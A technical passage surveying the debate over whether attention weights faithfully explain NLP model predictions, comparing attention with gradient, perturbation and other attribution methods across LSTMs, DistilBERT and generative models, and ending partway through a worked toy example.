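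Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

### What Jain and Wallace measured

Their main model is a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. They trained it on seven binary classification datasets, four question-answering tasks and one dataset of sentence pairs. They also trained a simpler feedforward model, in which each word's embedding passes through a linear layer on its own, so no hidden state contains information about other words.

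For each test text they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores. The gradient calculation leaves something out. Write $s = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ for the output before the final activation. Its derivative with respect to the embedding of word $i$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_t \alpha_t \frac{\partial (\theta \cdot h_t)}{\partial x_i} + \sum_t (\theta \cdot h_t)\, \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

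The first sum is the word's effect through the hidden states, and the second is its effect through the attention weights. Jain and Wallace cut the computation at the attention layer, which drops the second sum. They do this because a heatmap shows one fixed set of weights, and they want to measure how the output responds to a small change in a word while those weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out does not hold the weights fixed, because the model computes new ones for the shortened text. Attention correlates about as weakly with gradients as with leave-one-out, so the cut is probably not the reason the correlations are low.

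The table gives the mean tau for each dataset. A range covers the classes of a dataset or, for bAbI, three separate tasks.

| Dataset | Average length | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Feedforward: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
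| Tweets on drug reactions | 20 | .45 | .29–.40 | .71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | .35–.42 | .32–.35 | .75–.77 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,858 | .38–.47 | .38–.44 | .68 |
| Hospital records, anemia | 2,188 | .42–.43 | .42–.44 | .81 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 761 | .20 | .16 | .48 |
| bAbI (questions on artificial stories) | 8–421 | .17–.30 | .11–.31 | .66–.84 |
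| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | .36–.42 | .43–.44 | .53–.59 |

A tau of 0.40 means that the two attributions put 70% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. On 20 Newsgroups the share is only 54 to 57%. Tau varies a lot between texts, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on SST. The correlation is statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review but for fewer than 60% of SST sentences, although the mean tau is almost the same. Longer texts contain more word pairs, which makes the same tau more likely to be significant, so significance is a poor measure of how strong the agreement is.

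These values also limit how far noise among unimportant words can explain the disagreement. If the two attributions agreed on only a few top words, tau would be near zero on long texts. It is about 0.4 both for sentences of 19 words and for hospital records of some 2,000, so the agreement must extend beyond the first few words. On a long text, perfect agreement on the top 22% of words and a random order below them would give 0.4. Loose agreement across the whole ranking could give the same value, and tau alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

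A tau of 0.4 counts against attention only if other methods agree more closely with each other on these models, so Jain and Wallace also compared gradients with leave-one-out. On average, the tau between those two is more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients, which puts it at roughly 0.6 on a typical classification dataset. SNLI is the only exception. Attention therefore agrees least with the other two, but gradients and leave-one-out have an obvious reason to agree, since both measure how the output responds when a word changes.

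### Why the recurrent encoder matters

Replacing the LSTM with the feedforward model raises the tau between attention and gradients to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification datasets. The formula above shows why. In the feedforward model, $h_t$ depends on word $t$ alone, so the first sum shrinks to a single term:

$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial (\theta \cdot h_i)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attention weight is now a factor in the gradient score. Much the same happens with leave-one-out. When word $i$ disappears and the remaining weights grow to add up to 1 again, the average hidden state changes by

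$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(h_\alpha - h_i),$$

which also contains $\alpha_i$. The high correlations in the feedforward model are therefore partly a matter of arithmetic. They stay below 1 because the other factor differs from word to word.

In the LSTM, a word affects the hidden states at many positions, and its gradient score adds up its effects on all of them. The attention weight at the word's own position is only one of many weights in that sum. Jain and Wallace also suspect that this mixing of words in the hidden states causes the low correlations.

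Their second experiment changed the attention weights and left the hidden states alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). For one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight "was", yet the output is 0.01 either way. They found such alternatives for many texts. The clearest exception was hospital records that the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words decide those cases.

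### The replies

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation results convincing and contest only the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review has 179 weights on average and the classifier outputs one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people use attention as one of several possible explanations, so the existence of another doesn't refute it.

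Two of their own experiments bear on the correlations. In the first, they trained the same LSTM with all attention weights held equal. On 20 Newsgroups the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so the model barely needs attention there. That doesn't by itself explain why 20 Newsgroups has the lowest tau, because AG News lost even less, from 0.964 to 0.960, and its tau is an ordinary 0.35 to 0.42. On the diabetes records, where attention helped most (0.775 against 0.706), tau is only slightly higher.

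The second experiment used the trained LSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights also gave better results on the other three datasets, though by smaller margins. The weights therefore do pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that they are faithful, because useful words would help the simpler model whether or not the LSTM had relied on them.

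Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by changing its weights rather than by computing correlations. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the output layer. This tests the importance of hidden states rather than words, and they describe it as the lowest standard that attention should meet. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models applied attention to words and others to whole sentences.

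Removing the hidden state with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, between 84% and 90% of documents kept their label whichever of the two was removed. Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one after another until the label changed. They compared several orders of removal, including one based on the attention weights and one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to those weights. In all 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order changed the label first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

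This gradient has an advantage because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, and the test changes weights. The result still supports Jain and Wallace without assuming that gradients are right, because the test measures how soon the label changes. It also fits their account of the encoder, because attention did about as well as the gradient or better in models without an encoder. Some later summaries are harsher than the findings. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that the model often performed well without its high-attention tokens and sometimes failed badly without low-attention ones. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states rather than tokens, and when the state with the lower weight had the larger effect, the two weights were usually close.

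Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to show a developer which input words mattered to a prediction, when gradient and removal methods address that question directly. These methods usually take account of the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Computing a gradient takes only one extra line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradients when they could just use the gradients.

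Their argument depends on what the methods compute, not on any correlation, so it holds even if gradients are imperfect. It gives no basis for choosing among the alternatives, and they decline to endorse one. They warn that removing words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in probability may have nothing to do with the missing word's importance. They also note that classification may be the wrong place to study attention, because equal attention weights make translation models much worse but hardly affect classifiers. They report that even in translation, gradient-based methods matched words to their translations better than attention did. Other researchers responded by changing the training so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word.

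### Agreement as evaluation

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth when interpreting low correlations with attention, and they acknowledged that any threshold for a good enough correlation is subjective. Other researchers soon used the same comparison to rate new methods, counting higher agreement as better, an approach known as "agreement as evaluation".

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow, their two methods for tracing attention back to the input. They measured each method's Spearman correlation with gradients and with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word with the unknown-word token. Their main model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT, using 100 sentences from SST-2.

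| Attention scores | Verb model, word replacement | Verb model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, first layer | .69 | .53 | .12 |
| Raw, last layer | .29 | .46 | .09 |
| Rollout, last layer | .71 | .54 | .13 |
| Flow, last layer | .70 | .61 | .14 |

Abnar and Zuidema conclude that both methods improve on raw attention. This is clearly true for the last layer of the verb model, but raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout without multiplying any matrices. On DistilBERT, all the correlations are so low that the differences hardly matter. If agreement measures quality, none of these methods is any good on DistilBERT, a conclusion the paper doesn't draw.

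*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema never tested their scores against relevance labels independent of the network. The verb task offered a partial check, since the grammatical subject determines the right answer, but they used that check only in a few worked examples.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used this comparison in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* to test whether sparsity makes attention easier to interpret. Sparse attention gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero, and its supporters hoped that the few remaining weights would show which inputs matter. Meister and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with different degrees of sparsity. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and input word importance fell as attention became sparser. In general, attention agreed better with the importance of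 hidden states than with that of words, as one would expect if each state mixes information from several words. Meister and colleagues caution that importance scores are not ground truth, but suggest that sparsity may make attention less faithful.

The fall in correlation may be partly an artefact of tau-b, which adjusts for ties but cannot reach 1 when only one of the two lists contains them. Suppose that a review of 179 words has ten non-zero attention weights and that no two gradient scores are equal. Even if the attributions agree on every pair that attention doesn't tie, tau-b is only 0.33. With a hundred non-zero weights, the limit would be about 0.9. Greater sparsity therefore lowers the highest possible correlation, regardless of faithfulness. The later *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of an already trained transformer sparse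 and obtains much simpler internal circuits, but warns against treating them as complete explanations of the model's behaviour.

### Attention in large generative models

Most of the models in the original dispute had one or two attention layers. A large generative model has many layers with many heads each, and the usual shortcut is to average all the weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that such averages can be quite inaccurate, and they replaced the plain average with a learned one. Write $\alpha_{\ell h, i}$ for the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to part $i$ of the input, such as a sentence, while the model writes its answer. The score is

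$$a_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha_{\ell h, i}.$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues find the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ by removing random parts of the input from a set of training examples, recording how the probability of the model's answer changes, and fitting the coefficients to predict these changes. Scoring a new text then requires no removals, and the scores were about as accurate as those of methods that run many removals for every text. When the model was asked about the shortest field goal in a football report, one head attended to the three field-goal distances, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. An average would weight all three heads equally. Because the researchers both train and test the method on removals, its success shows that attention contains information about the effects of removal, but not that removal is the right standard.

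In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared averaged attention with gradients in seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens under each method, deleted the rest, and checked whether this preserved the original prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that, unless the selections are the same size, an attribution can score better just by leaving more information in the input.

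On SST-2, attention did better than gradients in all seven models, but it beat random tokens in only 45% to 68% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Across four datasets, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In these cases, the gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence, so a low correlation with gradients would not be evidence against attention here.

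These results depend on how one removes a token. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention won 86% of the comparisons when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but only 43% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. The gradient score barely changed, from 84% to 83%, so attention ranked first only when they deleted tokens.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for attention. They gave language models a passage with a true-or-false question, removed one sentence at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "true". The average attention to a sentence explained a median of only 0.5% of the variance in these changes, and attention rollout explained 0.3%. Each comparison used attention from one model and removal effects from another, because the study tests whether an open model can help explain a closed one.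 But attention is very similar across the open models, with about 90% of the variance in common. Together, the median figures imply that a model's own attention could explain at most about 14% of the variance in its own removal effects.

Part of this failure arises because attention weights cannot be negative, while a sentence that favours "false" has a negative effect. Even if attention tracked the size of every effect perfectly, its correlation with the signed effects could be close to zero. Attention scores also depend on how the weights are combined. Rollout shared at most 5% of its variance with the average or the maximum of the weights. A claim that "attention" agrees or disagrees with another method is therefore hard to interpret without the formula that turned thousands of weights into one score per token.

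Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, arguing that the formal arguments against it are mistaken. They extract part of the attention matrices, which they call efficient attention, and report that it is minimally necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. This defends a processed version of the weights, not the heatmaps that Jain and Wallace criticised. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side has a definitive theory, since Jain and Wallace and their critics relied mainly on experiments.

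Some methods now combine attention with other attribution techniques. The paper on controlled retained information introduces Grad-ELLM, which uses both gradients and attention to score the tokens behind each generated word. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention into established explanation methods, though it describes the direct use of attention as debated. The case against using raw or averaged weights as attributions remains strong, but the weights of well-chosen heads can predict the effects of removing text, and plain gradients are not always better.

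## Many methods compared on the same classifier

If gradient and perturbation methods also disagree with each other, a low correlation between attention and one of them is weak evidence about attention in particular. Neely and colleagues tested whether they do by running six methods on the same predictions. They published the comparison in a workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), and extended it a year later.

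### Six methods on two models

Neely and colleagues used two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and three sets of text pairs (MNLI, SNLI and Quora). In Quora, the model judges whether two questions are duplicates. For each dataset, they trained three copies of a bidirectional LSTM with attention and three of DistilBERT, each from a different random seed. They then explained each copy's predictions on 500 test examples, so each average covers 1,500 predictions.

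The six methods were attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Attention means the raw attention weights for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau over all tokens for nine of the fifteen pairs of methods, on one dataset of single texts and one of paired texts.

| Pair of methods | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, LSTM | Quora, DistilBERT | Quora, LSTM |
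|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | .14 | .13 | .16 | .04 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | .05 | .11 | .06 | .01 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | .13 | .14 | .23 | .09 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | .29 | .50 | .14 | .21 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | .06 | .47 | .003 | .19 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | .05 | .87 | .06 | .29 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | .04 | .81 | .05 | .24 |
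| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | .50 | .97 | .47 | .74 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | .45 | .87 | .60 | .62 |

On DistilBERT, only the last two pairs agree moderately, with a tau between 0.39 and 0.60 across the five datasets. Every other pair stays below 0.29. The methods in each of these two pairs share an implementation, so their agreement is, if anything, lower than expected. Sampling noise from the random baselines probably explains some of the disagreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP.

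LIME and DeepLIFT have the lowest tau, 0.003 on Quora. With 1,500 predictions, that is indistinguishable from zero, so on average LIME's ranking of the words in a pair of questions doesn't help predict DeepLIFT's. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reach a tau of 0.87 on the LSTM, which means they put about 93% of token pairs in the same order. With the same model on Quora, their tau is only 0.29, which corresponds to about 65% of pairs.

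Methods with the same theoretical aim can also disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their tau on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2021 that attention flow also yields Shapley values, so Neely and colleagues added it on the four datasets with texts short enough to compute it. Its tau was 0.02 to 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and 0.12 to 0.23 with Deep-SHAP.

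### The effects of the model and the task

The next table averages tau over several pairs of methods to show the effects of the model and the task more clearly. It leaves out the two pairs with a shared implementation. "Attention" is the average over the five pairs that include attention, and "others" is the average over the remaining eight.

| Dataset | Texts per input | DistilBERT, attention | DistilBERT, others | LSTM, attention | LSTM, others |
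|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | .10 | .10 | .13 | .66 |
| IMDb | 1 | .19 | .11 | .22 | .66 |
| MNLI | 2 | .22 | .18 | .24 | .36 |
| Quora | 2 | .14 | .06 | .05 | .23 |
| SNLI | 2 | .17 | .10 | .27 | .22 |

On the LSTM, the methods other than attention agree well on single texts and much less on pairs. Text length probably isn't the reason, because agreement is equally high on the short sentences of SST-2 and the much longer reviews of IMDb. The tasks also differ, since both single-text tasks are about sentiment and the pair tasks are about how two texts relate. The LSTM also has a different output layer for pairs. It encodes each text separately, then combines the two averages with their absolute difference and their product. The data can't show whether the number of texts, the type of task or the output layer lowers agreement.

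On DistilBERT there is no such gap. The highest average (MNLI) and the lowest (Quora) are both on pair tasks. Neely and colleagues conclude that methods agree more on single texts, "especially" for the LSTM, but these averages support the conclusion only for the LSTM.

Switching from the LSTM to DistilBERT matters most on single texts, where the average falls from 0.66 to about 0.10. On SNLI it falls only from 0.22 to 0.10. Poor accuracy can't explain the drop, because DistilBERT is more accurate on all five datasets. However, DistilBERT also has about five times as many parameters and was pretrained on a large body of text, so comparing these two models can't show that the transformer architecture accounts for the whole difference.

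In the same table, attention on the LSTM is an outlier on every dataset except SNLI, which was also the one exception in Jain and Wallace's comparison. On DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other methods at least as well as they agree with each other. Rejecting attention rollout on DistilBERT because of its low correlation with DeepLIFT or LIME would therefore mean rejecting those two methods as well.

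Agreement with attention may also depend on how much the model needs its attention weights. Neely and colleagues retrained DistilBERT with all attention weights held equal. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.60 on MNLI, from 0.87 to 0.77 on SNLI, from 0.89 to 0.83 on Quora, and by only one or two points on SST-2 and IMDb. Except on IMDb, rollout agreed best with the other methods on the datasets where accuracy fell most. This pattern is only suggestive, given five datasets and one exception, but it fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention is more likely to be informative when the task requires it.

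### How much agreement varies between predictions

Agreement between two methods can vary widely from one prediction to the next. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP have a mean tau of 0.56 on SNLI with DistilBERT, but the standard deviation is 0.36. The two methods agree almost completely on some sentence pairs and hardly at all on others. A practitioner who checks only a few examples could easily misjudge how well two methods agree.

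For pairs of methods with a low average tau, the spread is often no larger than chance would produce. Two unrelated rankings of 20 tokens have an average tau of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, LIME and DeepLIFT have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so there is little sign that they agree well on some sentences and contradict each other on others. On the same dataset with the LSTM, attention and DeepLIFT also have a low mean, 0.14, but their standard deviation is 0.26, so their agreement does seem to depend on the sentence.

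The DistilBERT results hold up better in other work than the LSTM results. The next table compares the two studies' average tau for the four methods based on backward passes (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP variants), including the pairs with a shared implementation:

| Dataset and model | Neely and colleagues | Jukić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SST, LSTM | .87 | .50 |
| IMDb, LSTM | .78 | .47 |
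| SST, DistilBERT | .19 | .15 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | .26 | .18 |

Both studies found low agreement on DistilBERT. On the LSTM, their average agreement differs by more than 0.3, even though Jukić and colleagues found perfect agreement between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. The cause is unclear, but each group trained its own models and they selected texts differently (Neely and colleagues dropped IMDb reviews of more than 240 tokens, about a fifth of the total). High agreement on an LSTM may therefore depend on details of the model or the attribution software that neither group set out to test.

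### Topic classification of news

In their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues used an LSTM that sorts AG News texts into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For the methods that rely on random samples, they either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more than earlier work recommended. Insufficient sampling is therefore less likely to have caused disagreement here than in studies that used few samples.

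For the top 11 tokens, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were both below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Over all tokens, Spearman's correlation was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, but only 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. The four gradient methods agreed best with each other. Integrated Gradients agreed least with the other three, though still much more than it did with LIME or KernelSHAP.

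Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's tau on the same rankings. For normally distributed scores, Spearman values of 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to a tau of roughly 0.27 to 0.42. This range is below the taus of 0.44 to 0.65 that Neely and colleagues found between LIME and the four backward-pass methods for their LSTM on single texts, but well above most of their DistilBERT results.

Later summaries of this study can mislead. Sarpong and Commey describe its results as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, but the correlations vary too much with the data for one threshold to summarize them. On images, Krishna and colleagues found that the two perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both scored whole regions of the picture. The gradient methods Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which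 scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On news texts, however, the gradient methods agreed best.

Krishna and colleagues also found more disagreement on text than on tabular data, and suggested that disagreement may grow with the number of features. The measures exaggerate this effect, because chance gives a rank agreement of 0.14 for the seven features in their data on criminal defendants, but only 0.02 for the news texts. A fair comparison would have to correct for this difference. On Neely and colleagues' LSTM, average agreement was the same for SST-2 and IMDb, which suggests that longer text does not necessarily lower agreement.

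### Which methods agree most

The evidence for text is contradictory on whether methods from the same family always agree best. If they did, a practitioner could run one method from each family. Krishna and colleagues found the gradient methods closest to each other. Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement between two perturbation methods, Partition SHAP and LIME, and note that this conflicts with Krishna and colleagues' finding.

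Their data was e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which human annotators highlighted the words that explain each label. They fine-tuned DistilBERT with ten random seeds and explained the copy whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. The pairs of methods fell into three groups:

- Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially when $k$ was small.
- Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was in the lowest group.
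- The remaining pairs were in between, including the plain gradient with each of the two perturbation methods.

The plain gradient was therefore closer to LIME than to gradient times input, although both gradient methods start from the same derivative. Krishna and colleagues had found the opposite on news texts, where the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top tokens. On tabular data in the same study, however, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

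The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Krishna and colleagues | Kamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Topic of one text | Relation between two sentences |
| Model | LSTM | DistilBERT |
| Average length | About 44 words | 21 tokens |
| Perturbation methods | LIME, KernelSHAP | LIME, Partition SHAP |
| Gradient methods | Plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input |
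| Tokens compared | Top 11 by absolute score, and all tokens | Top $k$ by score, for several values of $k$ |

The figures from Neely and colleagues help to separate the first two differences, since they cover both models and both kinds of task. On the LSTM with single texts, the setting closest to that of Krishna and colleagues, Integrated Gradients agrees more with DeepLIFT, a related method, than with LIME (0.87 against 0.50 on SST-2, and 0.73 against 0.65 on IMDb). On SNLI, which contains the same sentence pairs as e-SNLI, that difference disappears even on the LSTM (0.25 with DeepLIFT against 0.27 with LIME). On DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients agrees more with LIME on SST-2, Quora and SNLI, and slightly more with DeepLIFT on IMDb and MNLI.

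So the close agreement among gradient methods seems to occur mainly in LSTMs that classify single texts, which accounts for half of the conflict. Neely and colleagues have no comparable result for the other half, the close agreement between Partition SHAP and LIME, because LIME was their only perturbation method.

The choice of SHAP method may explain part of it. KernelSHAP treats every token separately, while Partition SHAP works through groups of neighbouring tokens. A study that used both on the same predictions could test this. The small values of $k$ also favour the pair of Partition SHAP and LIME, since agreement between the other pairs rose as $k$ grew.

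The handling of negative scores may also affect agreement. Krishna and colleagues selected the top tokens by absolute score, but Kamp and colleagues describe selecting the tokens with the highest scores, which would leave out a word with a large negative score. In a sentence that the model labels a contradiction, Integrated Gradients may give a negative score to a word that the two sentences share, whereas a gradient length can only be positive. This could lower agreement between the plain gradient and signed methods, but it would not explain why Integrated Gradients disagrees with LIME, which is also signed.

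Results from a larger classifier only weakly support the idea of families. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues sorted medical abstracts by disease using a DeBERTa-v3 model with about 400 million parameters, six times as many as DistilBERT. The average Jaccard index for the top 20 tokens was 0.27, so two methods typically shared eight or nine of the 20. SHAP and LIME had the highest average of any pair, 0.31, followed by gradient times input and a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients, at 0.30. SHAP and this attention method had the lowest, 0.19.

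Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods of the same family agree most, but they put occlusion, their version of leave-one-out, in its own category. If occlusion is grouped with SHAP and LIME as a perturbation method, agreement averages 0.27 for the three pairs within that family and 0.26 for pairs that combine a perturbation method with a gradient or attention method. Occlusion agreed more with gradient times input (0.29) than with LIME (0.23).

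These averages come from only five abstracts, one per category, which is far too few to rank the pairs of methods. The values for SHAP and LIME range from 0.14 to 0.53. The researchers chose abstracts that the model classified correctly and that contained clear medical terms, which may have raised agreement. The study does show that low agreement also occurs in models larger than DistilBERT.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found a similar division in a related field. Methods for tracing a language model's output to its training documents agree moderately within families and less across them.

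### Generative language models

A classifier gives one output per text, but a generated answer contains many tokens, each with its own attribution. Comparing methods on a generative model therefore also requires choosing whether to explain a single token or combine the scores for all of them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that noise can build up over the generation steps and that the distribution of scores varies considerably between methods. Two studies that combine the steps differently may therefore report different agreement for the same pair of methods.

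Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention and gradient scores for the generative model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 85 documents. The attention score is the attention an input token receives, averaged over all heads and output positions and weighted by the size of the vector that each head passes on from that token. The gradient score measures how strongly the model's outputs at all later positions respond to a small change in the token's embedding. They removed the effect of a token's position in the document from both scores before comparing them.

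The Spearman correlation between attention and gradient scores averaged 0.635, and 0.534 with unweighted attention. These values correspond to a tau of roughly 0.45 and 0.37, well above the tau of 0.05 to 0.19 between rollout and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT. When Maiorca and colleagues paired the attention scores of one document with the gradient scores of another, the correlation was only 0.02, so the agreement depends on the text.

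This is not evidence that attributions agree better on generative models, because the comparison is easier in several ways. Both scores are averages over a whole document, and averaging removes differences that would lower agreement on a single prediction. Both are also magnitudes, so the two methods can't disagree about signs. In addition, the two quantities are closely related mathematically. In a single attention layer with fixed weights, the derivative of the output at position $t$ with respect to token $s$ is a sum over heads of the attention weight $A^{(h)}_{s,t}$ times a matrix $W^{(h)}$:

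$$\frac{\partial\, \text{output}_t}{\partial x_s} = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{s,t}\, W^{(h)} \qquad (s \neq t).$$

The attention weight appears directly in the gradient, much as it did in Jain and Wallace's feedforward model, and Maiorca and colleagues use this relation to explain the correlation. Real models have many layers, so the correlation is well below 1. Replacing attention with gradients in the same model changed the ranking more than replacing the model did. With a similar procedure, the weighted attention of one model had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of the 66 others they tested, which is higher than the correlation between attention and gradients. Part of this gap arises because an average over many models contains less noise than the scores of one.

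Attention and removal agree much less. Chlenski and colleagues' figures imply that they share at most about 14% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of no more than about 0.37. This comparison is closer to how people use attributions in practice, because the effect of removing a sentence can be positive or negative and concerns one answer at a time.

Other studies compare attributions with explanations that the model writes itself. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to score every word in 100 film-review sentences and compared these scores with occlusion and LIME, using the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues. Outside researchers could not access the model's internals, which ruled out gradients. They could not access its probabilities either, so they used the confidence that ChatGPT stated in its answer instead.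 A stated confidence such as 0.8 or 0.9 is coarse, and removing a single word will often leave it unchanged, which probably creates many ties in the occlusion scores.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl and colleagues (2024) summarise the result by saying that the methods often disagree about which words matter and that none is clearly better than the others, but they consider 100 sentences a small sample. In their own study, they asked three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B) for the phrases behind each classification. They compared these phrases with attributions from gradient times input and from attention multiplied by its gradient.

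On 200 titles of food recalls, the models' stated phrases correlated positively with gradient times input in all three models, but with the attention method only in Llama 3. On 200 excerpts from film reviews, neither method correlated with the phrases. A recall title usually names the hazard in one or two words, such as "salmonella", while the sentiment of a review can depend on many words. Randl and colleagues suspect the correlation on food recalls is indirect. The stated phrase and the gradient may both point to the hazard because it determines the right answer, even if neither reflects the other. Agreement on texts with one obvious keyword is therefore weak evidence that two methods would agree on other texts.

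Some recent work on generative models chooses an attribution method for its faithfulness rather than its agreement with other methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains why a model wrote a wrong token rather than a particular alternative, by attributing the difference between the two tokens' scores. It uses AttnLRP because that method had proved more faithful than the alternatives. AttnLRP passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step.

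The older results on classifiers give reason to expect substantial disagreement on generative models, at least between methods that compute different things. DistilBERT is also a transformer, two independent studies found low agreement on it, and a classifier six times larger showed no sign of better agreement. The LSTM results are a much poorer guide, and they include nearly all the high correlations between methods that don't share an implementation.

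These figures do not carry over to other models or tasks. The figure for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 to 0.05 when the model changed but the dataset stayed the same, and from 0.87 to 0.29 when the task changed but the type of model stayed the same. Switching to a generative model changes both, and the model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of a few labels. Anyone who needs to know how far two methods disagree on a generative model will have to measure it on that model, using the kind of output they want to explain.

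## Why correctly computed attributions can differ

Two attribution methods can rank the words of a text in opposite orders even when both run without bugs or sampling noise, so low agreement doesn't show that either contains a mistake. Models with two or three inputs are enough to produce such a reversal, and their scores are easy to check by hand.

### Two words that do the same job

Suppose a film review contains "superb", "wonderful" and the weaker word "nice". Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 when these words are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the classifier's output be

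$$f(a, b, c) = \min(1, a + b) + 0.2c.$$

Either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for the full effect of 1, and "nice" adds 0.2. The output is 1.2 for the whole review and 0 for the baseline, in which all three words are absent. Five methods give these scores:

| Method | superb | wonderful | nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
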